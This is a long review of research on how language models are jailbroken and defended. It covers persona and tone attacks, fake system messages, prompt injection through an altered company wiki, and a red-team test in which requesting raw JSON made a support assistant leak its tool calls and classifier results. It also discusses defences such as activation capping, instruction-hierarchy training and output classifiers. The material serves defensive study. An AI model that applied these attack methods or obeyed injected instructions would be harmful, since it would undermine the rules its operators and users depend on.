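The idea goes back at least to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A language model given the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant produces what such an assistant would plausibly write. Developers strengthen this character through prompts and further training, but the model has also learned from novels, film scripts and interviews full of other characters. As a conversation continues, the user's messages add to the description of the character and can overwrite it.

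Shanahan and colleagues also argue that the model never fully commits to one character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. In the same way, several characters remain possible at each point in a conversation, and the conversation narrows them down. On this account, a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down", so a jailbreak doesn't expose the model's real self.

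The argument is conceptual and mainly concerns models before safety training. Safety training could in principle teach a model to refuse in every character it plays. Researchers have looked for representations of characters in models' activations to find out how far it does.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

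*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers can also monitor a conversation by measuring how far the model's activations point along *v*. Chen and colleagues applied these methods to traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

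*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Anthropic researchers, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. The team had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions. They discarded answers that didn't express the role and averaged the models' activations over the rest.

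Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant almost at the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. When they pushed two pretrained models without chat training along this axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Much of the assistant character therefore seems to come from pretraining.

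The team tested persona jailbreaks with 1,100 pairs of a character description and a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3–88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the question came alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly replacing them with harmless advice rather than refusals. Because the prompts stayed the same, the change in activations caused the reduction.

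The character descriptions were in the system message, where an operator's instructions belong. A model that adopted the character had therefore not misidentified the source of the instruction, so role confusion can't explain these successes. Because of this placement, the figures also don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed with the same text.

Distance from the assistant also only partly explains harmful answers. In another test, the models first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often harmful answers followed, with correlations of 0.39–0.52, so distance accounts for 15–27% of the variation. Answers close to the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.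 Leaving the assistant character seems to make harm possible, and the new character's traits then matter a great deal.

A model can also move along the axis without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. The latest user message predicted a model's position well. In one example, Qwen began in the role of an insider-trading broker and drifted back towards the assistant end after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused the next harmful question about half the time.

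Models may be less stable in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, including models trained to reason. But it measured changes in identity and manner, so it doesn't show that the drift made these models more harmful.

### Keeping a model near its default

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop models from moving too far from the assistant. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation *h* only when its position along the axis *v* falls below a threshold τ:

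*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along the axis, assuming *v* has length 1. With a threshold of 5, an activation at 7 does not change. For an activation at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and moves it to 5. The team applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-play data, which is about where the average assistant answer lies.

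Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the rate of harmful answers started between 65% and 89%, a 60% cut would leave it at roughly 26–35%, still far above the rate without a jailbreak. The team chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the trade-off may look slightly worse on new ones.

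None of the four tests measures how well a model plays a character its user legitimately wants. In the broker example, the capped Qwen still took the role and steered its answers towards legal alternatives. This is encouraging, but it is only one conversation, and a novelist might find the same change unhelpful. Lu and colleagues tested no leading commercial models and ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off.

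The axis may also not be the only way to separate the assistant from other characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only for measurement. It reports that individual features inside a model can shift the model between assistant and role-play, including some that are almost never active when it answers as the assistant. This supports the idea of a learned character, but suggests that a model held in place along one axis could still move away from that character in other ways.

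### Changing only the tone

A user can also change the tone of a request without asking the model to play a character. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests from three public collections in eleven tones, such as polite, fearful and threatening, while trying to preserve their meaning. They made the rewrites with fixed templates and with GPT-4.1, then tested them on 16 models. The GPT-4.1 rewrites raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points. On HarmBench, one of the three collections, the average success rate across the models rose from 10.4% with the original wording to 36.1%.

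These totals probably overstate the effect of tone. They appear to count a request as successful if any of its eleven versions worked, so they compare eleven attempts with one. Individual tones succeeded on only 2.3–13.8% of HarmBench requests, and eight of the eleven did worse than the original wording, which succeeded on 10.4% (although the figures may use different averages). It is fairer to compare the tones with one another, because each gets the same number of attempts. The best tone succeeded six times as often as the worst, and hostile tones generally did worse than friendly or anxious ones. Tone does seem to affect refusal, but it can make a model more likely to refuse as well as less likely.

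Panda and Rai suggest that safety training focuses on harmful requests in neutral wording, while models learn from ordinary text to cooperate with people who sound polite or vulnerable. Their explanation combines mismatched generalisation with competing objectives. As a defence, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each request in a neutral tone before the target model received it, and average attack success on HarmBench fell to 11.0%, close to its original level.

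GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, so its errors could affect every stage. Compared with human raters on 400 answers, it missed harmful content in 6% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The rewrites are a bigger worry, because a model asked to make a request sound compassionate may also make it milder or vaguer.

### Prediction or explanation after the fact

The two causes are flexible enough that almost any successful jailbreak can be made to fit at least one of them. This makes it easy to classify attacks that already work, and researchers continue to use the causes for this purpose, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are still poorly understood.

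Wei and colleagues did better than this, because they used the two causes to design new attacks. Two of these attacks each worked on 86–93% of 317 requests, across GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and the team had not seen these requests while designing the attacks. The causes evidently helped them find effective attacks.

These explanations were less helpful in predicting which individual prompts would work. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play jailbreaks that all relied on detailed instructions for playing a character. Against GPT-4, three worked on 50–75% of requests and the fourth on none. The fourth worked on 53% when they moved it into the system message. The character was the same, so the location of the instruction must have mattered. Competing objectives can explain this if GPT-4 gives system instructions more weight, but the theory did not predict that the prompt would fail in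 the user's turn.

Experiments that control a defence's training data test mismatched generalisation more strictly. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trained a defence that adjusts a model's activations, starting with one family of attacks in the training data and adding five more in stages. For one family, harmful compliance, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 35.8 to 1.9 after its examples joined the training data. Another family's score stayed between 35 and 39 while the researchers added other families, then fell to 7.8 when they added its own examples together with those of the last two families. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, although the defence is an addition to the model and may generalise differently from ordinary safety training.

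*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training on three kinds of unfinished prompt made a model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) is more relevant to JSON prompts because it changed the structure of requests while keeping their meaning. It found that leading models of the time were vulnerable to such changes.

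Safety training can still help against attacks it doesn't include. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. Training on several types of jailbreak improved resistance to methods the models had not seen. Even a version trained on a single source of jailbreaks resisted several methods better than a model with more conventional safety training. The way a model is taught to respond to examples apparently matters, as well as their variety.

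Even someone who knew the training data could not fully predict which jailbreaks would work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 one-billion-parameter models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They tested every version on 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how similar the sets of successful prompts were across models.

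| What differs between two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the text, altered the results far more than reordering the safety examples did. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. Differences like these cannot be predicted from what the training data covers, because the data was the same.

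Still, a correlation of 0.811 leaves much for the theory to explain. The prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on a model from another run. The choice of data also accounted for about half of the variation between models in overall jailbreak success rate. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of a commercial system.

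Mismatched generalisation is therefore more useful for predicting that a neglected kind of request will cause trouble than for predicting which prompt will succeed, so a model's resistance to known jailbreaks is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between success rates for known and novel attacks. A developer could measure this gap for personas by leaving whole families of characters out of safety training and testing the model on them.

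## The view that instruction priority can be trained

If developers patch safety training one persona or format at a time, attackers can keep looking for ones the training missed. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have tried to avoid this by training models to rank the system message above the user's message. A model that always followed this ranking would not need to have seen a particular persona or JSON layout before to resist it.

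### Learning which instructions to ignore

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) made this proposal in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Computer scientists had solved that problem decades earlier by giving programs different levels of access, and they wanted to do something similar for instructions.

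A model that ignored users would resist their attacks but be useless, so models have to learn which user instructions conflict with higher-ranked ones. Suppose the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman. The model should agree to speak Spanish if a user asks, since that is compatible with the role, but it should not agree to become a gardening helper. Wallace and colleagues want the model to ignore such a conflicting instruction where it can, and to refuse if it can't proceed otherwise.

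The training data covered both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split them into parts. The researchers placed the parts in different roles and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had come in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For example, if the system message asks for a translation into Spanish and the user's text contains an order to print something else, the model should translate that order into Spanish.

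The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. Explaining the ranking in the system message without training worked much less well. But the trained model refused harmless prompts more often on two tests, one with questions about the system message and one with requests inside known jailbreak prompts.

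Wallace and colleagues left some attacks out of training, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords, to see whether the model had learned a general rule. Resistance to these attacks still rose by up to 34%, and the team concluded that the model had internalised the hierarchy. The jailbreak results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The training data included users telling the model to become DAN, with a refusal as the correct answer, so persona attacks weren't entirely new to it. The team also put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so learning to favour that message would not help the model resist them. The model may instead have learned to distrust text that looks like a jailbreak, which would also explain why it became more likely to refuse harmless requests written in the same style.

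### The written rule on structured text

OpenAI later wrote the ranking into its *Model Spec*, including a rule on which parts of a message can contain instructions. Under the October 2025 version, the model should look for instructions only in the Spec itself and in unquoted plain text from the system, developer and user. That passage doesn't name JSON, unlike the 2024 rule quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

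A user could still give a block of JSON authority by pasting it and asking the model in plain words to apply its settings. The block should then have the user's authority but presumably no more, because users can't give authority they don't have. A system message that forbids disclosing the PIN would still override a setting that permits it.

Even a legitimate user can unknowingly direct an assistant to follow an attacker's instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered. The procedures now include disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out these steps and ask for confirmation before doing anything.

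The Model Spec also describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to show the model, so text under a user tag isn't necessarily a request. Developers need another way to mark data, and the Model Spec's message format has a separate content type for untrusted text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labels become a security requirement once models learn to trust them, because software that puts an attacker's text under a privileged tag gives that text more influence.

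### How IH-Challenge trains the ranking

Getting a model to follow the written rule is harder. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can fail a test with conflicting instructions because the task was difficult, even if it ranked the instructions correctly. They use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. If another model assigns the scores, the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. It can also score well by refusing every request that mentions a password, without having learned to rank instructions.

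The IH-Challenge dataset is designed to avoid these problems. A language model first wrote task templates, each with a high-ranked instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi" or never reveal a PIN, and a blank for a lower-ranked message. For each template, it also wrote a short grading program and sample answers that should pass or fail. Its developers kept only the templates whose programs graded the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer would usually mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. Each program checks only the high-ranked instruction, so it works with any message in the blank.

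During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the blank. It writes a message meant to make the target model break the high-ranked instruction, tries it on the current version of the target and gets the program's grade for the answer. It can revise the message a limited number of times, and the final version goes into the template. The target then answers the completed prompt several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that passed more likely. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them against an improving target.

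Some tasks have a single rule, and others combine two to six. In another group, the model has to process the untrusted message without obeying it, for instance by finding the last city mentioned and reporting it in an exact format. In the last group, refusing a harmless request counts as a failure. The team also mixed in a small number of ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve the model's general abilities.

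Guo and colleagues trained a version without the over-refusal tasks to see what those tasks contributed. Its average robustness, meaning how often it obeyed the higher-ranked instruction in a conflict, was slightly higher, at 95.7% compared with 94.1% for the version trained with them. But it scored only 83.1% instead of 95.0% on the over-refusal tests, and 61.3% instead of 77.3% on helpfulness in safety-related conversations.

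### What changed in GPT-5-Mini

The team applied this training to GPT-5-Mini. Higher is better in every row of the table.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks defended against adaptive human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System–user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
| Developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
| System–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
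| Prompt injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injections, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The result against human attackers probably understates the improvement, because they made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The perfect score on OpenAI's internal injection test is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, since that test uses a fixed set of attacks and the model improved only slightly on CyberSecEval 2.

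The lack of progress on system–developer conflicts is harder to interpret, and Guo and colleagues don't explain it. Both of the judging errors they publish involve a developer message that conflicts with a system message, so some of the remaining 14% could be mistakes by the judge. If the score is right, developer messages override system messages about as often as before, even though the training helped with conflicts involving users.

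Safety rules are usually absent from the text the model receives, but Guo and colleagues wrote a safety policy into the system message. On a set of difficult conversations chosen to represent real use of OpenAI's products, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of helpfulness.

This could help against plain role-play. When a user asks for a villain's monologue and the system message doesn't mention harmful content, the request doesn't conflict with anything in the model's context. A written policy gives the model a basis for playing the villain while withholding the forbidden details. But the conversations resembled ordinary use rather than jailbreaks, so the fall to 0.7% doesn't show how well the policy would hold up against a persona designed to defeat it.

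The training also had drawbacks. The model won fewer comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, on questions typical of ChatGPT use, and it did worse on a measure of whether users would like its style. Its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions barely changed. These drawbacks would affect every customer, including the great majority who never attack the model, even if they seem small next to the security gains.

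### Fake system messages

The most relevant test for jailbreaks that look like configuration files used impersonation attacks, the fake system messages described earlier. It was one of three tests that used the same kinds of task as the training, but with attacks held out from it. The other two used attacks from a separate model and from people. The trained model did significantly better on these tests.

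The paper describes 16 robustness tests, and its overall average also covers 16. If they are the same tests, the published scores for the other 13 imply that these three averaged roughly 72% before training and 93% after. The impersonation score could be higher or lower than these averages.

The result suggests that training can make a model less likely to accept a user's claim to speak for the system, which is roughly what a defence against configuration-like JSON needs to do. However, the attacking model was encouraged to try many strategies during training and may well have discovered fake system messages, so the general trick may have been familiar even though the test attacks were new. Guo and colleagues also did not compare the same claim in prose and in JSON, so any benefit against the JSON version is an inference.

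### Preference training with five levels

OpenAI's experiments used at most four roles, but commercial systems can have more sources of instructions. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on a five-level hierarchy. From highest to lowest priority, the levels were the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. The researchers tested conflicts between all ten pairs of levels.

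They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, one answer follows the higher-ranked instruction and the other follows the lower-ranked one. Training shifts the model towards the first. The standard method treats every violation as equally serious, so Bolliger and Jäger added an offset, δ, to the loss that training tries to reduce:

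loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ)

Here Δ is how far training has moved the model's log-probabilities towards the correct answer and away from the wrong one. The constant β is 0.1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger offset keeps the loss high until the model prefers the correct answer more strongly. In the version that worked best, the offset for an instruction at level *i* threatened by one at level *j* was

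δ = 0.3 × (*j* − *i*) × (4 − *i*)

with the platform at level 0 and tool output at level 4. The offset is therefore larger when the two levels are far apart and when the threatened instruction ranks high. If tool output tries to override the platform's rules, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. If it tries to override the user's message, δ is only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing by β gives the target for Δ, which is 48 in the first case and 3 in the second.

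The model also received two signals about where each piece of text came from. Special markers showed where each level began and ended, and every token carried an extra learned vector, called a segment embedding, that identified its level. Like the altered position IDs that Wang and colleagues used, this vector is separate from the text itself, so an attacker can't imitate it by writing in a particular style.

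| Version of the model | Followed the higher level | Followed it in plain text | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Standard preference training | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Offset based on distance only | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Offset based on distance and rank | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
| Distance only, without segment embeddings | 67.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% |

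The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% exaggerates what the training achieved. The original model had never seen the special markers, and it gave an empty answer to about half of the conflict prompts that contained them. When the researchers presented the same conflicts as plain text, the original model followed the higher level 66.0% of the time, and the best trained version did so 79.3% of the time. That gain of 13 percentage points is probably a better measure of how much the training improved the model's handling of priorities.

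Removing the segment embeddings lowered success in conflicts by only about four points, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. Bolliger and Jäger think it could detect that a passage had been marked off but not which level it belonged to, so it refused structured prompts by default. A commercial model that did this would frustrate programmers.

Conflicts between neighbouring levels remained the hardest. The best version resolved 71.9% of them correctly, compared with 97.5% of conflicts between the platform and tool output. This is a concern for prompts that imitate settings, because genuine user settings rank only one level above the user's message. But Bolliger and Jäger did not test such prompts. They also trained a single small model, ran each version once and did not let attackers adapt to the defence.

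### Steering a model as it answers

A provider can also change how much influence each instruction has without retraining the model. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this with a method called V-Steer, which acts on the model's attention heads. These are components that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head multiplies a vector *v*ₜ from every token *t* by a weight αₜ, then adds up the results. V-Steer inserts another factor, *m*ₜ:

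head output = Σₜ αₜ *m*ₜ *v*ₜ

The method first estimates how much each instruction contributes, through each head, to the first token of the answer. Where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more, it sets the factor *m*ₜ to 3.5 for the higher-ranked instruction and 0.25 for the lower-ranked one. The factor is 1 for all other text. For example, hypothetical contributions of 2 from the system message and 6 from the user's message would become 7 and 1.5.

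Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on the formatting conflicts from *Control Illusion*, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Steering raised the share of conflicts in which the models followed the system message from 4–18% to 70–92%. When the system message instead included a sentence stressing its own importance, the share was at most 32%. That sentence barely changed which heads favoured the user's instruction, which may explain why firmly worded system prompts help so little.

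The researchers also compared V-Steer with HieraCRO, a training method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2026, on IHEval, a broader test that also includes conversation history and tool output. When combined with a prompt stating the ranking, V-Steer did slightly better on three of four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 47.6% and HieraCRO 46.5%, compared with 11.4% for the unmodified model. On the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, V-Steer scored 33.0% and HieraCRO 41.8%. Steering therefore seems competitive with training on these models, although more than half of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were still wrong.

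V-Steer works only if the words belonging to each instruction are identified. The simplest version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, which usually contains the question as well. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting that multiplied the user's contribution by 0.75 limited the loss to 1.9 points and still raised compliance with the system message in one set of conflicts from 6.8% to 60.6%. Even when the instructions were compatible, the standard version of V-Steer lowered Llama's scores on the two safety tasks by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

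In V-Steer, whoever marks the text decides which instructions take priority. Zeng and colleagues showed this with two instructions attributed to people of different rank. When they marked the higher-ranking person's instruction as the one to weaken, Llama-3.1-8B followed it 14.9% of the time instead of 42.1%. The method could help against fake system messages. If the provider's software marks the real boundaries between messages, a fake system message in the user's turn should lose influence along with the rest of that turn, however official it sounds. This follows from how V-Steer works, but it needs testing against attackers who know about the method.

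V-Steer also bears on whether models mistake the source of an instruction or recognise it and disobey, though it doesn't settle the question. Since neither the text nor the tags changed, the models must have been able to carry out most of the system instructions they had been ignoring. They failed because those instructions had too little influence, which could happen if the models mistook the source or if they recognised it but gave the instructions too low a priority.

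The results of the three methods can't be ranked because the models had different starting points and took different tests. Before training, GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-ranked instruction in 84% of conflicts, while most of the open-weight models did so in less than 25%. Of the three teams, only Guo and colleagues report results against people who could revise their attacks.

### A general rule or a list of known attacks

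Critics of this approach say a model can improve on such tests by learning what attacks look like. Ye and colleagues make this argument about models that resist forged reasoning, and it could apply equally to fake system messages.

The main reply is that the improvement extends to tasks the training didn't include. Guo and colleagues used 12 tests from outside IH-Challenge, including some with secret answers to maths problems and some with long conversations written by human attackers. The average score rose from about 89% to 95%, so failures fell by roughly half. Most of the tasks were unlike those in training, and many could not be graded by a program. Memorised attack wording is unlikely to explain gains across so many kinds of task.

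The gains were larger on familiar tasks, though. By the rough calculation above, failures fell by about three-quarters on the three tests with held-out attacks but familiar tasks. The training therefore transfers to new tasks, but with some loss. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the improved GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. New attacks can still work, but this alone doesn't show that the model learned only patterns, because it could have learned the right rule and still apply it unreliably.

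Tests in which the same kind of request is sometimes allowed provide better evidence. In TensorTrust, an academic test, a model must protect a secret or a restricted phrase. The trained model resisted 91% of users' attempts to override a developer's message, up from 76% before training. Guo and colleagues also changed the higher-ranked instruction so that it no longer conflicted with the request. The model then complied 90% of the time, compared with 91% before training. Training seems to have made the model better at checking a request against the higher-ranked instruction. If it had only made the model more likely to refuse suspicious wording, the model should have refused more of the permitted requests too.

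That is a gain, but in these tests the permission came from a genuine higher-ranked message. A fake configuration file puts the permission in the user's turn, so the model would also have to recognise that the permission came from the user.

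## The view that protection must sit outside the model

Even after GPT-5-Mini was trained on IH-Challenge, human attackers succeeded against it on about 12% of tasks. Some security researchers doubt that training can bring this figure to zero, and they want the software around the model to limit what a successful attack can do.

People who hold this view argue that a model reads a single string, and any token in it can affect any token the model writes later. Role tags are tokens too, so they influence the output but don't isolate one part of the string from another. Training can make it very unlikely that a line on a web page changes what an agent does, but nothing in the model's design makes it impossible. Testing can't rule it out either, because a benchmark of known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds, as Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

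*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both agents and their defences rely on current language models. It recommends that developers build more limited agents, designed so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

How much a guarantee matters depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that very occasionally breaks a rule may be tolerable, but an assistant that does so probably isn't if it reads strangers' emails and can send money. Moving the protection outside the model doesn't guarantee anything by itself, because some outside protections are language models that an attacker can also fool. The firmest guarantees come from ordinary programs that enforce a fixed rule regardless of what the model writes.

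### How a grammar controls the output

Constrained decoding is a simple case of a program outside the model overriding its output. The program blocks any token that would break a formal grammar or schema. A JSON schema lists the fields that the output must contain and the values each field may take.

Suppose a café's ordering program has a schema with one field, "size", whose value must be "small" or "large". Ignoring spaces, only two outputs fit: `{"size":"small"}` and `{"size":"large"}`. The software first turns the schema into a grammar, then repeats three steps for every token:

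1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score.
2. The software works out which tokens could come next in a valid output, and changes the scores of all the others to minus infinity.
3. The model picks from the tokens that remain, and the software moves to the next position in the grammar.

At the start, the model can only write an opening bracket. The field name must come next, so the model has no real choice until it reaches the value.

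To put this more exactly, let *A* be the set of tokens that would keep the text so far a valid beginning of some permitted output. This is the condition in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026). If *h*ₜ is the model's score for token *t*, the probability of that token is

*P*(*t*) = exp(*h*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*h*ₛ), if *t* is in *A*;
*P*(*t*) = 0, otherwise.

The sum runs only over the tokens *s* in *A*. For example, a customer might ask for a medium coffee, which the café doesn't sell. The scores below are invented, and for simplicity each possible value is one token.

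| Token | Score | Probability without the grammar | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "medium" | 3 | 64% | 0% |
| "sorry" | 2 | 24% | 0% |
| "large" | 1 | 9% | 73% |
| "small" | 0 | 3% | 27% |

The café will receive a valid order for a drink the customer didn't ask for. The grammar blocked the apology as well as the medium coffee, because the schema gave the model no way to decline. A better schema would include a value such as "unavailable".

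Providers can also let a refusal override the schema. The developer AI醬 (2026) reports in *Day 16：「請回傳 JSON」只是請求，不是保證* that Anthropic's documentation allows for this. When Claude refuses for safety reasons, its reply may not fit the schema, and the interface marks it as a refusal so that the receiving program can handle it.

Constrained decoding is fast enough to use routinely. *XGrammar* (2024) reports that working out the permitted tokens took under 40 microseconds per token for JSON schemas.

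### Schemas as a channel for instructions

The wording of a schema's field names also affects the content of an answer. The decoder forces each name into the output, and the model then generates the value with that name in its context. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested this on harmless tasks by renaming the field that held the model's reasoning. The new name could change the accuracy of the final answers even though the structure, field types and decoder stayed the same. The effect depended on the model and on whether an instruction appeared in the prompt, the field name or both.

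The field names in a JSON schema therefore work as instructions. The sender of the request chooses them, but they appear in the assistant's turn under a real assistant tag. Ye and colleagues argue that models treat text in their own style as their own. If so, they may be even more likely to do this when the text also has an assistant tag. Nobody seems to have tested this with role probes.

A filter that reads only the messages can miss instructions placed in a schema, because software often sends the schema separately from the prompt. Security researchers warned in 2025 that structured output could undermine a model's safeguards in this way. The risk is small if only the developer's code can set the schema, but larger if customers or other programs can supply one with each request. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a decoder built to accept grammars while running.

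A service that accepts outside schemas can run the same safety checks on field names, descriptions and permitted values as it runs on prompts, or it can accept only schemas from an approved list. An approved list is less flexible but much easier to verify, since a person can read every schema on it.

The finished output needs checking too. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared four models that took orders either with a schema or with only a written request for JSON. The schema made little difference to how often gpt-oss-120b understood the order correctly (81.3% with it and 83.0% without). For Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, the schema reduced unsafe acceptances only from 45.0% to 41.7%. A schema can require the quantity to be a whole number, but it can't check that the customer asked for that quantity.

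The paper recommends checking each order against the catalogue and the safety policy before carrying it out. If a safety-critical field fails the check, the program should ask for clarification instead of correcting the value itself. Storing the model's output with the checker's decision also lets developers find out later which of the two was wrong.

### A support assistant that leaked data in JSON

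A recent security test shows what can happen when nobody checks the output. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant before its release. The assistant relied on a rule in its system prompt to protect information about itself. The testers made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129, which all asked the assistant about itself in some way, failed.

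The assistant began to disclose internal data after the testers changed the answer format to raw JSON. It revealed its tool calls, internal documents for support staff and the results of its own safety classifier, but never the system prompt. According to El Yadini, a rule of this kind "reads the question, not the answer". For instance, nothing in a customer's question about an insurance claim looks like an attempt to extract internal data, so the problem is visible only in the reply.

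El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The case supports filtering, but "only" is probably too strong. If the software had kept the classifier's results out of the model's context, changing the format could not have revealed them. Filtering is harder to do without when the assistant needs the documents in order to answer.

Such a filter could still allow JSON. The developer knows which fields a customer should see, so a program could remove the rest. To protect a secret PIN, the program could search every reply for the four digits, though it would miss a PIN written in words.

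This was one customer's system, and Quarkslab didn't know which model it ran on. The published demonstration uses an imitation health insurer and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. El Yadini says the demonstration shows the mechanism but not the success rates of the original test.

### Classifiers for questions and answers

A filter for open-ended content has to judge meaning, because developers can't list every harmful sentence the way they can list the permitted fields of a support reply. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to do this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training that starts from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic used it to generate artificial examples, then trained one classifier to check what users write and another to check the model's reply as it appears.

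Output classifiers are an attractive defense against role-play jailbreaks because they can check a reply for harmful content without considering the story around it. If the reply contains a working recipe for a weapon, a classifier can flag it whether a fictional villain recites the recipe or it appears in a JSON field.

The first version of this system sharply cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts in Anthropic's tests, but it added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and describes a cheaper successor.

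Their main change was to judge each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The word "yes" is harmless on its own, but it discloses part of a PIN if the user has just asked whether the first digit is 1. An output classifier that checks only the reply can't detect this. Cunningham and colleagues call the replacement an exchange classifier, and it took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair.

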